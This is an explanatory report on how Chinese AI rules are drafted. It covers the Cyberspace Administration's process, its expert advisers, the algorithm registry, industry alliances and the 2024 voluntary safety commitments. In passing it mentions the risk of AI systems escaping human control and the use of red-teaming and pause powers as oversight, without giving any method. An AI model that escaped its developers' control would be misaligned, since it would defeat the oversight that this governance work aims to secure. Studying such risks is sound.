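# How technical experts shape AI safety rules in China

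## Who writes China's AI rules, and in what order

China has no general law on artificial intelligence and instead has separate rules for different kinds of service. Rules have covered recommendation algorithms since 2022, synthetic media and chatbots since 2023, and AI companions since July 2026. Ministries and agencies wrote nearly all of these binding rules, relying on outsiders including law professors, engineers, company policy staff and state research institutes. Most of the drafting happens in private. To judge whether a particular expert changed a particular rule, a reader first needs to know which documents are binding, who drafts them, and when people outside government can influence them.

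### Which documents bind

Du (2020), writing for the legal website China Justice Observer, sorts Chinese legal texts into four descending levels. The constitution comes first and laws second. The third level includes the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and the fourth includes the rules of individual ministries.

The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the president signs the order that promulgates them. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text in China Daily, 2023) lets the drafters of a bill that raises specialised questions invite experts to join them or hand the drafting to experts altogether. National laws barely address AI so far. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article committing the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention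 and security supervision. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 law-firm overview, the article creates no detailed duties for companies. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but it had published no official draft of an AI law by the time of that overview.

China's main AI rules come from ministries and agencies, whose departmental rules bind companies unless they conflict with a law or State Council regulation. None of the main AI rules is itself a State Council regulation. The premier signs those regulations, and the body that drafts one must submit dissenting views on the main issues along with its text.

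A Chinese rule's title is a poor guide to its legal rank. The Library of Congress's *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) warns that "measures" and "provisions" may come from either the State Council or a ministry, and that ministries cannot use the title "regulations" (*tiaoli*). It is more reliable to check who signed the order issuing the text. If the premier signed it, the text is an administrative regulation, and if a minister did, it is a departmental rule. A text with neither kind of order is probably a "regulatory document", a category that includes most notices and opinions and should not have the force of law. English-language writing tends to call every Chinese AI rule a "regulation", which makes most of them sound one level higher than they are.

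Technical standards are separate from this ranking. The Standardization Administration of China issues two main types: mandatory standards (marked GB) and recommended standards (GB/T), which are formally voluntary. Recommended standards carry more weight than that status suggests, because regulators and companies widely refer to them when assessing compliance. The agency issued 27 AI-related standards in 2025. Guidance carries even less weight than standards. It includes the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Framework), which catalogues AI risks and countermeasures, and a series of practice guides that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as help with implementation rather than binding regulation.

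The labelling of AI-generated content shows how technical standards add detail to regulations. The 2022 rules on synthetic media told providers to put a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public, but did not define "conspicuous". A technical standard added detail in 2023. In 2025 regulators issued separate labelling measures, which require both labels that users can see and identifiers in a file's metadata, and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specified how to implement them. Technical knowledge counts for more in writing the standards because they are more exact than the rules, and a computer scientist can contribute much more to a metadata specification than to a general duty to label.

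### The bodies that write them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has drafted most of the binding AI rules. Founded in 2014, it is both a party office and a state agency, and its main job is controlling online content. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society's 2026 map of the agencies involved, argues that this dual role ties AI regulation directly to information control.

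The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, works on standards and co-signs many of the CAC's rules. It also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a technical think tank whose staff have worked closely with the CAC. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is the standards committee that turns CAC rules into technical requirements and publishes the Safety Framework. The State Council, which ranks above the ministries, stayed out of the first AI rules, but any national AI law will have to pass through it. Its legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation.

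Outside experts are useful to the CAC because it has the power to regulate AI but limited expertise in it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, has produced the most detailed account of how the first rules came about. His *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) describes a CAC with long experience in policing content but limited in-house knowledge of the technical and legal detail of AI. He cites a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting at which representatives of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The Asia Society's analysts see the same problem with the most capable models, since the agencies with power to regulate them lack specialised testers and the Chinese institutions that can test them have little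 regulatory power.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", depending on context. When the CAC asks a company for an *anquan* self-assessment of its algorithm, translators usually write "security", though "safety" would also be correct. "Content *anquan*" refers largely to detecting illegal or harmful material. The word can therefore cover forbidden speech, a data breach, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. How often a rule mentions *anquan* is thus poor evidence that its drafters were worried about severe AI risks.

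### From first draft to signature

Sheehan reconstructs the following sequence for the rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media:

1. One bureau of the CAC writes a draft, with outside experts advising and sometimes writing passages themselves.
2. The other bureaus of the CAC comment.
3. Other ministries and agencies comment.
4. The CAC publishes the draft, and companies, experts and ordinary citizens comment.
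5. The ministries and agencies comment again, this time on a revised text.
6. The CAC publishes the final version, often with other agencies as co-signatories.

Sheehan adds that the process is not identical for every rule and only appears to have applied to these two. Even so, the order of the steps affects how much anyone can influence the text. Three of the four rounds of comment take place inside the party-state. The public round comes after two of them, when the CAC's bureaus and the ministries have already commented on the approach. An expert whom the CAC invites at the first step can help decide what the rule is about, while one who comments at the fourth is responding to a nearly complete text.

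Who gets that invitation depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus leads, because each bureau chief has a network of advisers and some chiefs prefer lawyers to engineers. The CAC does not name the lead bureau. Sheehan infers it from the address for public comments, and so attributes the first two rules to the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law and the draft generative AI rule to the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau.

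Agencies that co-sign a rule can influence its content. The CAC issued the 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms alone, but four agencies signed the final version, including the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair business practices, which Sheehan thinks the competition authority most likely requested. Outsiders can compare the published draft with the final rule, but the public round and the second ministry round both took place between those texts, so the comparison alone cannot show which round led to a change.

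### The policy funnel

Drafting is the last stage of a longer process. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes that process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world events and conditions, such as a new product or a scandal, create a problem. Party ideology and the priorities of Xi Jinping, China's leader, determine whether it is treated as a problem and which solutions are unthinkable. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do. The party and state bureaucracies then turn some of those ideas into rules.

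The rule on recommendation algorithms passed through all four. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and that he did not want to teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, replied within the month that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms, and in September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing a news story, but Toutiao had given that choice to software. In 2019 the CAC assigned an industry alliance to work on the technology. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms in a long list of subjects for legislation, and the CAC published its draft rule in August 2021.

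The actual sequence was less orderly than this account suggests. The CAC had ordered app stores to block Toutiao downloads for three weeks in April 2018, before the alliance began its study. Sheehan also reads the Central Committee's list as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years establishing itself as the regulator for the topic and then got it onto the party's agenda. On his reading, the agency took the idea to the leadership before the leadership issued it as an instruction.

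Rules on deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, developed less directly. A face-swapped television clip went viral in February 2019, and by April a legislative subcommittee had announced a civil code amendment to address the practice. A popular face-swapping app caused a second outcry in August, and in November the CAC and two other bodies issued a hurried rule on online audio and video. A dedicated rule on synthetic media came only in 2022, after the alliance had studied the technology and the Central Committee had called for action. Sheehan notes that the topic never underwent rigorous ideological analysis, so one layer of the funnel played little part.

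He acknowledges this, writing that the layers are porous and that proposals "pinball forward and backward" through them. But because the layers can come in any order and vary in importance from case to case, the model is hard to contradict with the history of any particular rule. It works better as a list of forces to look for than as a way of predicting when a rule will arrive.

Sheehan found no sign up to 2023 that Xi had managed the AI rules himself. State media did not describe him as directing them, and the texts lacked the uncompromising stance that usually marks his interventions. Top-level attention has grown since then. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in the country. His attendance does not show that he shaped any rules, but accounts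 of his role based on evidence up to 2023 may now understate it.

### The main rules and their dates

The table lists the main instruments, including non-binding ones for comparison. Dates up to 2023 come from Sheehan, except the date the generative AI rules took effect, which comes from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Dates for the 2026 rules on ethics review and AI companions come mainly from Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

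| Instrument | Issued by | Dates | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, public security ministry, competition authority | Draft 27 August 2021; signed 31 December 2021; in force 1 March 2022 | Yes |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (synthetic media) | CAC, MIIT, public security ministry | Draft 28 January 2022; signed 25 November 2022; in force 10 January 2023 | Yes |
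| Interim Measures for generative AI services | CAC with other agencies | Draft 11 April 2023; issued July 2023; in force 15 August 2023 | Yes |
| Safety Framework | TC260 | Version 1.0 September 2024; 2.0 September 2025; 3.0 2026 | No |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | CAC with other agencies | Issued 2025; in force 1 September 2025 | Yes |
| Measures on AI ethics review (trial) | MIIT and nine other bodies | Issued 2 April 2026 | Yes |
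| Interim measures on AI companions | CAC and four other agencies | Draft December 2025; issued 10 April 2026; in force 15 July 2026 | Yes |
| Opinions on AI agents | CAC, MIIT, state planning commission | Issued May 2026 | No |

Legal 500 says the ethics review measures took effect in March 2026, but Concordia AI reports that they were released after that. The measures are the exception to the CAC's dominance, since MIIT led them.

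The four rules in the table with a known draft date took between about three and ten months to go from draft to final text. This fast pace favours experts who have an answer ready when a problem appears. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor and insider whom Sheehan lists among the notable scholars in China's AI governance debates, calls the approach problem-driven, application-oriented and iterative, meaning that regulators respond to observable risks in products already in use, then build the next rule on the last. If that is right, a sociologist with interviews from injured delivery drivers can make a case more easily than a researcher worried about a kind of AI failure that has not happened yet. Version 2.0 of the Safety Framework does address loss of human control over AI, but only as guidance.

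### How to show that an expert mattered

The CAC does not publish a record of who proposed what, so claims about influence rest on indirect evidence, some of it much better than the rest.

Matching text is the easiest evidence of influence to find, but also the weakest. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind the app WeChat, proposed replacing the term "deepfake" with "deep synthesis". The new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before, and in January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft rule. Sheehan believes that Tencent nudged the regulators but concedes that how the term entered the draft "remains a mystery". Tencent may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may have picked up a phrase already in circulation. China's algorithm registry, where companies must file descriptions of influential algorithms, has at least three plausible sources: a Chinese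 legal scholar's 2016 proposal, a New York City directory that an expert mentioned to the CAC, and the Chinese state's long habit of making people register things. A researcher who studied only one of these would probably find a resemblance and could mistake it for proof of origin.

Timing can help show what influenced a rule when the rule soon follows an event and covers a subject its regulator doesn't usually address. In September 2020 a magazine investigation into the treatment of food-delivery drivers caused a national outcry. Within a year the CAC, which usually concerns itself with content, had published a draft with protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. But regulators were also running a campaign against the big platform companies in those months, and Xi was promoting "common prosperity", so a clause for workers might have appeared without the investigation. A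 publication that precedes a rule may also be a response to it, since a scholar who hears that a rule is coming has every reason to publish on the subject first.

Testimony from participants can settle some of this. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry led to the worker provisions. But people tend to overrate their own part in events, and some Chinese scholars advertise their role as advisers. A single rule may also involve more than a hundred experts, most of whom see only a fragment of the process. The testimony about the delivery drivers is more convincing than most because the advisers credited somebody else.

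Official acknowledgement is the strongest evidence of outside influence because it comes from the institution that controlled the text, but it is rare and selective. An article that accompanied the synthetic media rule presented it as a response to the Central Committee's call for action on deepfakes, which was true but did not explain the change of term. The subcommittee that amended the civil code in 2019 said that "some ministries" had raised the issue, without naming them. Officials have good reasons to credit their superiors and few to credit a company or a professor, so silence does not prove that an outsider had no effect, just as thanks do not prove that the text changed. An acknowledgement is most useful when it names both the contributor and the clause, and when readers can check the published draft to confirm that the clause changed.

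## Academic advisers who help regulators draft

The CAC has limited knowledge of AI law and engineering, so it consults outsiders throughout the drafting of a rule and sometimes asks them to write parts of it. It publishes little about who these advisers are.

### How the CAC consults

Sheehan describes several kinds of contact between the CAC and its advisers, from informal exchanges to formal workshops and commissioned reports. Some advisers only offer general ideas or react to a draft. The CAC sets up an "expert drafting small group" (专家起草小组 or 专班) for some rules, while for others it works with its advisers less formally. It does not always name the groups' members publicly.

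An adviser's employer occasionally reports a consultation. Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong made a special report for the International Cooperation Bureau* (2018) records that in March 2017 a CAC bureau invited one of the university's law professors to brief it on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. In this case, which did not concern AI, a single bureau chose its own specialist for a narrow question.

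The CAC also occasionally announces that it has appointed legal advisers to the whole agency. Such standing advisers are common in Chinese government because the central offices of the party and the State Council have told public bodies to appoint them. The Xiamen Municipal Government named its advisers in a 2022 notice on hiring legal advisers and legislative experts (*厦门市人民政府办公厅关于聘任市政府兼职法律顾问和立法咨询专家的通知*). It lists fifteen part-time legal advisers, five of them law professors and ten practising lawyers. A separate list of experts on legislation includes a town planner and the head of a technology company's legal department. A Chinese public body can therefore name its advisers, but even a full list for the CAC would not show which rules each person had worked on.

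Sheehan states that a single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts, but he gives no source for the number and does not name a regulation that reached it. The estimate may come from the advisers he spoke with who helped draft the rule on recommendation algorithms. It is also unclear whether it counts everyone who attended a workshop or only the people whom officials consulted individually. The number is reasonable evidence that the CAC consults widely, but it does not show how many people wrote any of the text, and that group is probably much smaller.

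Many of these experts work for the state but not for the CAC. Sheehan reports that the agency often uses scholars from think tanks attached to MIIT or the science ministry. Party ideology limits what any of them can propose, but they have more room to debate AI rules than most other subjects because the questions are technical and new, and ministries and state-owned companies have not spent decades defending positions on them.

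### How much the lead bureau matters

Sheehan plausibly claims that the lead bureau affects whether lawyers or engineers are heard, but there is little evidence for this. He presents it as a tendency and does not compare the advisers the two drafting bureaus used.

The texts of the rules allow a rough check. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted the rule on recommendation algorithms, and many of its provisions would be familiar to a lawyer. Users may turn off recommendations, delete the tags used to profile them, and demand an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. The Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau appears to have drafted the 2023 rule on generative AI, which covers more engineering by setting requirements for training data.

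Yet those requirements are poor evidence that engineers had much influence. The draft required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, although developers train language models on text from millions of websites and cannot check all of it. It also required the models' output to be "true and accurate", which no developer knew how to guarantee. Either the bureau did not ask engineers about these clauses or it did not take their advice. The final Interim Measures were much less restrictive, after a debate that included experts.

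Another weakness of the comparison is that a draft about chatbots would have dealt more with training data than a rule about news feeds, whichever bureau had written it. Regulators wrote the generative AI draft in response to ChatGPT, which came out five days after the CAC signed the rule on synthetic media.

### Zhang Linghan as an example

Zhang Linghan, one of the best-known scholars in this role, directs the Institute for AI Law and Governance at China University of Political Science and Law. Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023) identifies her as one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that has published her work, says she has "actively contributed to China's AI regulatory consultations". Its writer, who calls her a close friend, does not say which rules she advised on or what she proposed.

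Zhang's own 2026 article in China Daily explains the legal design of the rules but does not mention advising anyone. She writes that the rule on recommendation algorithms covers how algorithms operate in real services as well as their technical design. The rule on synthetic media places most duties on the company that offers the service to the public, which must label content, correct misinformation, file its algorithms, and manage its technology suppliers and users. The Interim Measures also focus on the service and leave developers more freedom in building the underlying model.

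This approach suits a regulator with few engineers. An official can hold a chatbot's operator responsible for what the chatbot tells the public without understanding how the model produced the answer. The approach is less suited to dangers that arise before a company offers a service, such as a developer losing control of a model during internal testing.

Zhang's article also leaves out much of the politics. Sheehan traces the first rule to the party's anger at the news app Toutiao. Zhang begins with information bubbles, manipulation of public opinion, unfair competition and opaque decisions, and mentions neither Toutiao nor the party. Both accounts could be accurate, since the rule addresses all of these things. But an adviser's published explanation is a better guide to how a rule is meant to work than to why officials wanted it.

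*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, recommends an interview in which she discusses how experts shaped amendments to the Interim Measures. Given this and the description in Geopolitechs, she likely played a real part in drafting, though none of this evidence ties her to the wording of a particular clause.

### Where the algorithm registry came from

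The algorithm registry is the best-documented case of a legal tool that combines ideas from scholars and officials. Its earliest public advocate appears to have been Liu Deliang, a legal academic. In 2016 the search company Baidu was under attack over the death of a student who had undergone a bogus medical treatment he found through one of its advertisements. At a forum of internet policy experts, Liu proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. Without one, he argued, neither regulators nor the public could know whether the company had altered its results for money. In 2019 he went further in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, calling for companies to be required to disclose their algorithms publicly so that society could oversee them.

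A second idea came from New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies used. An expert whom Sheehan does not name cited it as an example during the CAC's consultations on the recommendation rule. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their students' results with the results it had predicted. The public filings in China similarly give a short description of what an algorithm is for and how it works, but China's registry covers companies' algorithms rather than the government's.

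The CAC also had its own precedents. Chinese authorities have long made people file information about construction projects, books and the colour of their cars, a practice called *beian* (备案). Officials extended it to non-commercial websites after the internet arrived, and the CAC set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019. The recommendation rule applies the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". A 2018 CAC document on security assessments uses almost the same phrase, and Sheehan thinks the document was probably also the model for the self-assessment that companies must file.

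The evidence for these three sources varies in strength. The CAC's earlier documents best explain the wording, since the agency was reusing its own phrase. The New York directory is the only foreign model known to have come up during the drafting, though nobody has shown that the drafters copied it. Liu's proposal came first, but no evidence connects him to the text, and a state that registers so many things could have had the same idea without him.

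The timing also suggests that the registry came from officials and invited advisers rather than from public comments. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation from a Stanford University project, lists the notable changes between the August 2021 draft and the final rule. The list includes a ban on algorithmic fake news and protections for the elderly but not the registry, so the registry was probably already in the draft.

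### What the rule says about filing

Article 24 of the recommendation rule created the registry. A company that offers a covered service must file within ten working days of launching it. The filing includes the company's name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to make public. The company must report any change within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of ending the service.

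Article 25 gives the CAC and its provincial offices thirty working days to respond to a filing. If the materials are complete, they must accept it, issue a number and publish the entry; otherwise, they must refuse it and explain why. A company whose filing is accepted must display the number on its website or app. Regulators can warn a company that fails to file and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

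Under this wording, filing is a notification made after a service launches, and Article 25 lets regulators refuse a filing only if paperwork is missing. Other articles require security assessments and let regulators order corrections, but they do not require a service to have a filing number before it launches.

*Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a legal commentary that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in March 2022, fits this reading. It calls the registry an example of "flexible governance" and lists its functions as collecting information, publicising it and encouraging companies to govern themselves. It says that filing and self-assessment apply to services that can influence public opinion because these services involve national security risks. It does not list approving products before release as a function, though it says the system needs further refinement.

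### How filing became approval

The registry began to work differently in 2023, when generative AI services arrived in large numbers. The Interim Measures required providers of these services to meet the existing filing duties and did not explicitly change the procedure. But according to Sheehan, regulators began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe and secure. At first officials and companies settled whether a model met that bar through informal discussion. In October 2023, a standards body published a draft with specific tests.

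Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared China's algorithm register with Britain's register of government algorithms and found that China now has two filing tracks. Companies file ordinary algorithmic services entirely online. Providers of large models must also deal with local CAC offices in person, through repeated consultation and testing, although no rule explicitly provides for this. A company that does not complete the process may be unable to launch its service or may have to withdraw it, and some app stores will not list a new app without a filing number.

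A present-day filing is much longer than Article 24 suggests:

- **About the company:** its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and a letter of commitment.
- **About the algorithm:** technical details and a self-assessment on one of seven templates, which differ by type. The templates for recommendation and ranking systems concentrate on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, and those for generative AI on national security, misinformation and harmful output.
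- **About the product:** how users reach each function, how many use it every month, and how it protects minors.
- **For large models only:** the rules given to the workers who label training data, lists of blocked keywords and the questions used to test the model.

In the user manual that Sheehan examined, the CAC also asks companies to list the datasets they used to train the algorithm and to say whether the input data contains biometric or identity information. Each filing covers a single algorithm, so some companies have had to make more than five for the same app.

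By November 2025, the registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other organisations, according to a count by Pi and colleagues. Generative AI services for users made up 67.3% of them, and generative AI supplied to other businesses made up another 20%. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, while 76% of the organisations had only one. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared seven months before its language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Regulators therefore have a list of nearly every company offering such services in China, including small ones they might otherwise miss. Some local governments also use the registry to attract AI companies. Shenzhen, for example, offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

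It is less certain that officials have enough engineers to check what companies tell them. Pi and colleagues think the filings may require more detail than the authorities can verify.

The public sees very little of this material. The CAC publishes the names of the algorithm, company and product, the algorithm's category and main purpose, and the filing number. It does so in batches of Word documents, with no searchable database. The recommendation rule separately requires companies to explain the basic principles of their algorithms to users, but that requirement seems to have had limited effect. In August 2025, more than three years after the rule took effect, Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish these explanations, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

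Chinese lawyers have criticised the result. Liu Tianlong, a graduate student in AI law, examines the difficulties of the filing duty and how to improve it in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025). He finds that the legal nature of filing is disputed, the limits of what companies must submit are unclear, and the system lacks a proper mechanism for public disclosure. He wants the law to treat filing as an act of record, not a decision with its own legal effects, which would bring the registry closer to the text of Article 24.

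A person who proposes a rule may have little control over how officials use it. Liu Deliang wanted the public to be able to check on companies. If the CAC did take the idea from him, it kept the registration and dropped most of the public scrutiny. Whoever advised on Article 24 helped create a duty to notify, which officials later turned into a form of licensing without amending the article.

### Are the advisers mostly lawyers?

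Public accounts of who advises the CAC include almost no machine-learning researchers, but that does not mean the drafting groups are filled with lawyers. Sheehan names four scholars as especially notable in the debates on AI governance: Zhang Linghan, who works on law; Sun Ping, who works on the sociology of labour; and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan, who are policy scholars at Tsinghua University. None is a machine-learning researcher, and only one is a lawyer. Their prominence in this wider debate does not show that they belong to a drafting group. Without membership lists, nobody can calculate what share of the CAC's advisers come from each field.

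Public evidence probably exaggerates the imbalance, because law professors write articles about new rules as part of their job, while an engineer who corrects a definition at a closed workshop may leave no public trace. Sheehan says the CAC consulted both legal and technical experts, and much of the technical advice came through institutions, above all CAICT. Some eminent computer scientists also have other ways to be heard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, as an influential figure in CnAISDA, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

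Among individual academics publicly linked to the CAC's rules, scholars of law and society are much easier to find than people who build or test AI models. This matters most for frontier risks, where a drafter needs to know what a model can do and how to measure it. Legal scholars can still raise such risks, and AI Safety in China reports that a senior one has called for the central government to have the power to pause AI development. But someone with technical training would have to help define the test that triggers a pause.

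Researchers who could supply such a test cannot simply volunteer for a drafting group. Sheehan describes bureau chiefs who rely on people they already know, and he mentions no open call for advisers. According to ChinAI's summary of Zhang's interview, Chinese rules do not require developers of frontier models to carry out regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Oversight depends mainly on those same researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

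## Industry alliances and company research institutes

Engineers whom the CAC doesn't invite to its drafting groups can still reach the agency through their employers, which send staff to working groups, submit models for testing and publish policy papers. Much of this work goes through two bodies linked to MIIT. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) brings together private companies, state-owned enterprises, universities and government bodies. Several ministries pushed for its creation in 2017, and CAICT, MIIT's technical think tank, leads it in practice. Yu Xiaohui is both CAICT's president and AIIA's secretary-general, according to a July 2025 CAICT statement.

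AIIA works for the government as well as for its member companies. Before publishing a rule, a regulator can ask AIIA to hold workshops with company engineers, draft technical requirements and gauge what firms can manage. Companies, in turn, learn early what the regulator wants. AIIA's staff also overlap with the government's. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that a recent CAICT report had four authors, with affiliations to CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

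### The 2019 committee

In early 2019 the CAC asked AIIA to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led it in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with a CAICT director, Shi Lin, in charge. Sheehan reconstructs the committee's first year from a slide deck on AIIA's website, which documents its output well but gives little evidence of what the CAC did with it.

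The committee chose three subjects: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "content security", which mostly meant using AI to detect illegal material. It held seminars and workshops with academics, think tanks and the big platform companies.

The committee's work on recommendation algorithms went furthest. It drafted an "industry self-discipline pledge" in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for algorithms used in news and finance. By 2020 AIIA was offering to evaluate news recommendation systems against those requirements and certify them as "trustworthy". A certificate showed where regulation was heading and helped a company sell to government buyers, though it did not fully protect the company from legal trouble. AIIA and CAICT certify many other AI products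 in the same way, including facial-recognition turnstiles.

The committee mainly gathered information on deepfakes. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes and to send recommendations. It also drafted methods for evaluating detection tools and built a "prototype system for fabricated video management", about which little is known. The work on content security produced detection tools and standards and was not meant to lead to rules.

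Two of the pledge's promises closely resemble parts of the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which gives users control over recommendations and directs providers to "actively transmit positive energy". The resemblance does not show that the ideas came from the committee. In December 2019, while the committee was at work, the CAC issued a broader rule on online content, in which it told platforms to respect users' right to make selections and to "actively present" positive information. The CAC had commissioned the committee, so the pledge may simply have told the regulator what it wanted to hear.

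The committee's deepfake work anticipated the later rule less closely. It concentrated on detection, while the rule relies heavily on labels, watermarks and security assessments. A CAC rule of November 2019 had already required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning.

Researchers disagree about how much the committee mattered. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that the recommendations of AIIA's working groups were the foundation for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan, who examined the committee in more detail, claims only that it let the CAC learn about the technologies and try out possible interventions. His narrower claim fits the evidence better. Even by his account, the companies' engineers had a real role, because they could explain their systems to the regulator's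 chosen experts more than a year before the first draft rule appeared. Their employers still became subject to a binding rule, despite the pledge.

### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

Companies can also publish their own research to try to change how officials think about a technology. The best-known Chinese example in AI is Tencent Research Institute, Tencent's in-house policy think tank.

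By early 2020 regulators were clearly targeting deepfakes. Tencent owns streaming platforms, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, all of which could use AI-generated media, so it had reason to fear a broad crackdown. In May 2020 its institute published a report on AI-generated content that called 2020 the first year of commercial "deep synthesis". The report argued that using "deepfake" for all AI-generated content was "amateur and unscientific" and gave the whole technology a bad name. It described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare.

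The institute acknowledged dangers such as fraud, misinformation and election interference, and reviewed American and European legislative proposals as well as China's own rules. But it concluded that the technology would not undermine truth in society or endanger the world order, and that governments should be tolerant and prudent. Sheehan finds the argument convenient for Tencent but reasonable. Chinese policy writers were using a loaded word for a wide range of applications, and "generative AI" had not yet become the usual term.

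In December 2020 the Central Committee's programme for legislation still used the old term, calling for action on "deepfakes" (深度伪造). Thirteen months later the CAC published its draft rule on "deep synthesis" (深度合成), which does not contain the word "deepfake".

The scope had changed along with the name. Officials had mostly worried about face-swapping, but the rule covers the use of deep learning and similar methods to generate or edit text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Its main duties are as follows:

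- Providers must review users' prompts and the system's outputs, either by hand or with software.
- They must put a digital watermark in everything the system generates or edits, in addition to the conspicuous label on potentially misleading content.
- If a service edits biometric features such as faces, the provider must remind users to get the person's consent.
- Services that edit biometric features, or whose content might involve national security or the "nation's image", need a security assessment.
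- Companies that supply the technology to other providers must also carry out security assessments and file in the algorithm registry.

There is strong evidence that Tencent's institute introduced the term, but nobody has shown who changed the official wording between December 2020 and January 2022, or whether Tencent asked for the change. Regulators' use of the term also doesn't mean they accepted the institute's argument. The institute wanted them to hold back, but they wrote a rule with detailed duties for the whole industry.

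Sheehan suggests the report may even have backfired. Tencent grouped face-swapping with text generation and image enhancement to show how useful the technology was, and the CAC then regulated all of them together. He does not claim to have proved this, because the CAC may already have been planning a broad rule. If Tencent did widen the rule's scope, the harm to the company was probably limited, since the Interim Measures would have covered chatbots from August 2023 anyway.

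Tencent may also have benefited from the outcome, which Sheehan describes as potentially more far-reaching but somewhat less severe than a rule on deepfakes would have been. A law on "deep synthesis" treats the technology as an ordinary product that needs supervision, rather than as a kind of forgery. It is hard to measure this benefit or to determine whether Tencent won or lost overall.

### The safety commitments of December 2024

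AIIA used much the same approach when large language models arrived. In September 2023 it founded a Safety and Security Governance Committee to support policymaking and study AI risks, and put Shi Lin in charge again. The committee previewed a risk management framework that December.

A year later, on 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed a set of voluntary promises that CAICT had drafted through AIIA. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as well as China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Under the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to:

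- appoint a leader and a specialised team for AI safety, set "realistic" risk baselines and take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models;
- have experts attack its models to find weaknesses before each release or update;
- protect training data from tampering and restrict access to users' data;
- test its infrastructure for vulnerabilities and prepare for emergencies;
- tell the public about its models' abilities, limits and risks;
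- research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

Singer compares these promises with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of the language is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to identify danger thresholds and say what they would do if a model reached them. A Chinese signatory chooses its own baseline and does not have to say what would stop a release. It could therefore find a serious danger in testing, release the model with some precautions and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. Singer suggests that the government did not want to seem to be overregulating AI while counting on it for growth.

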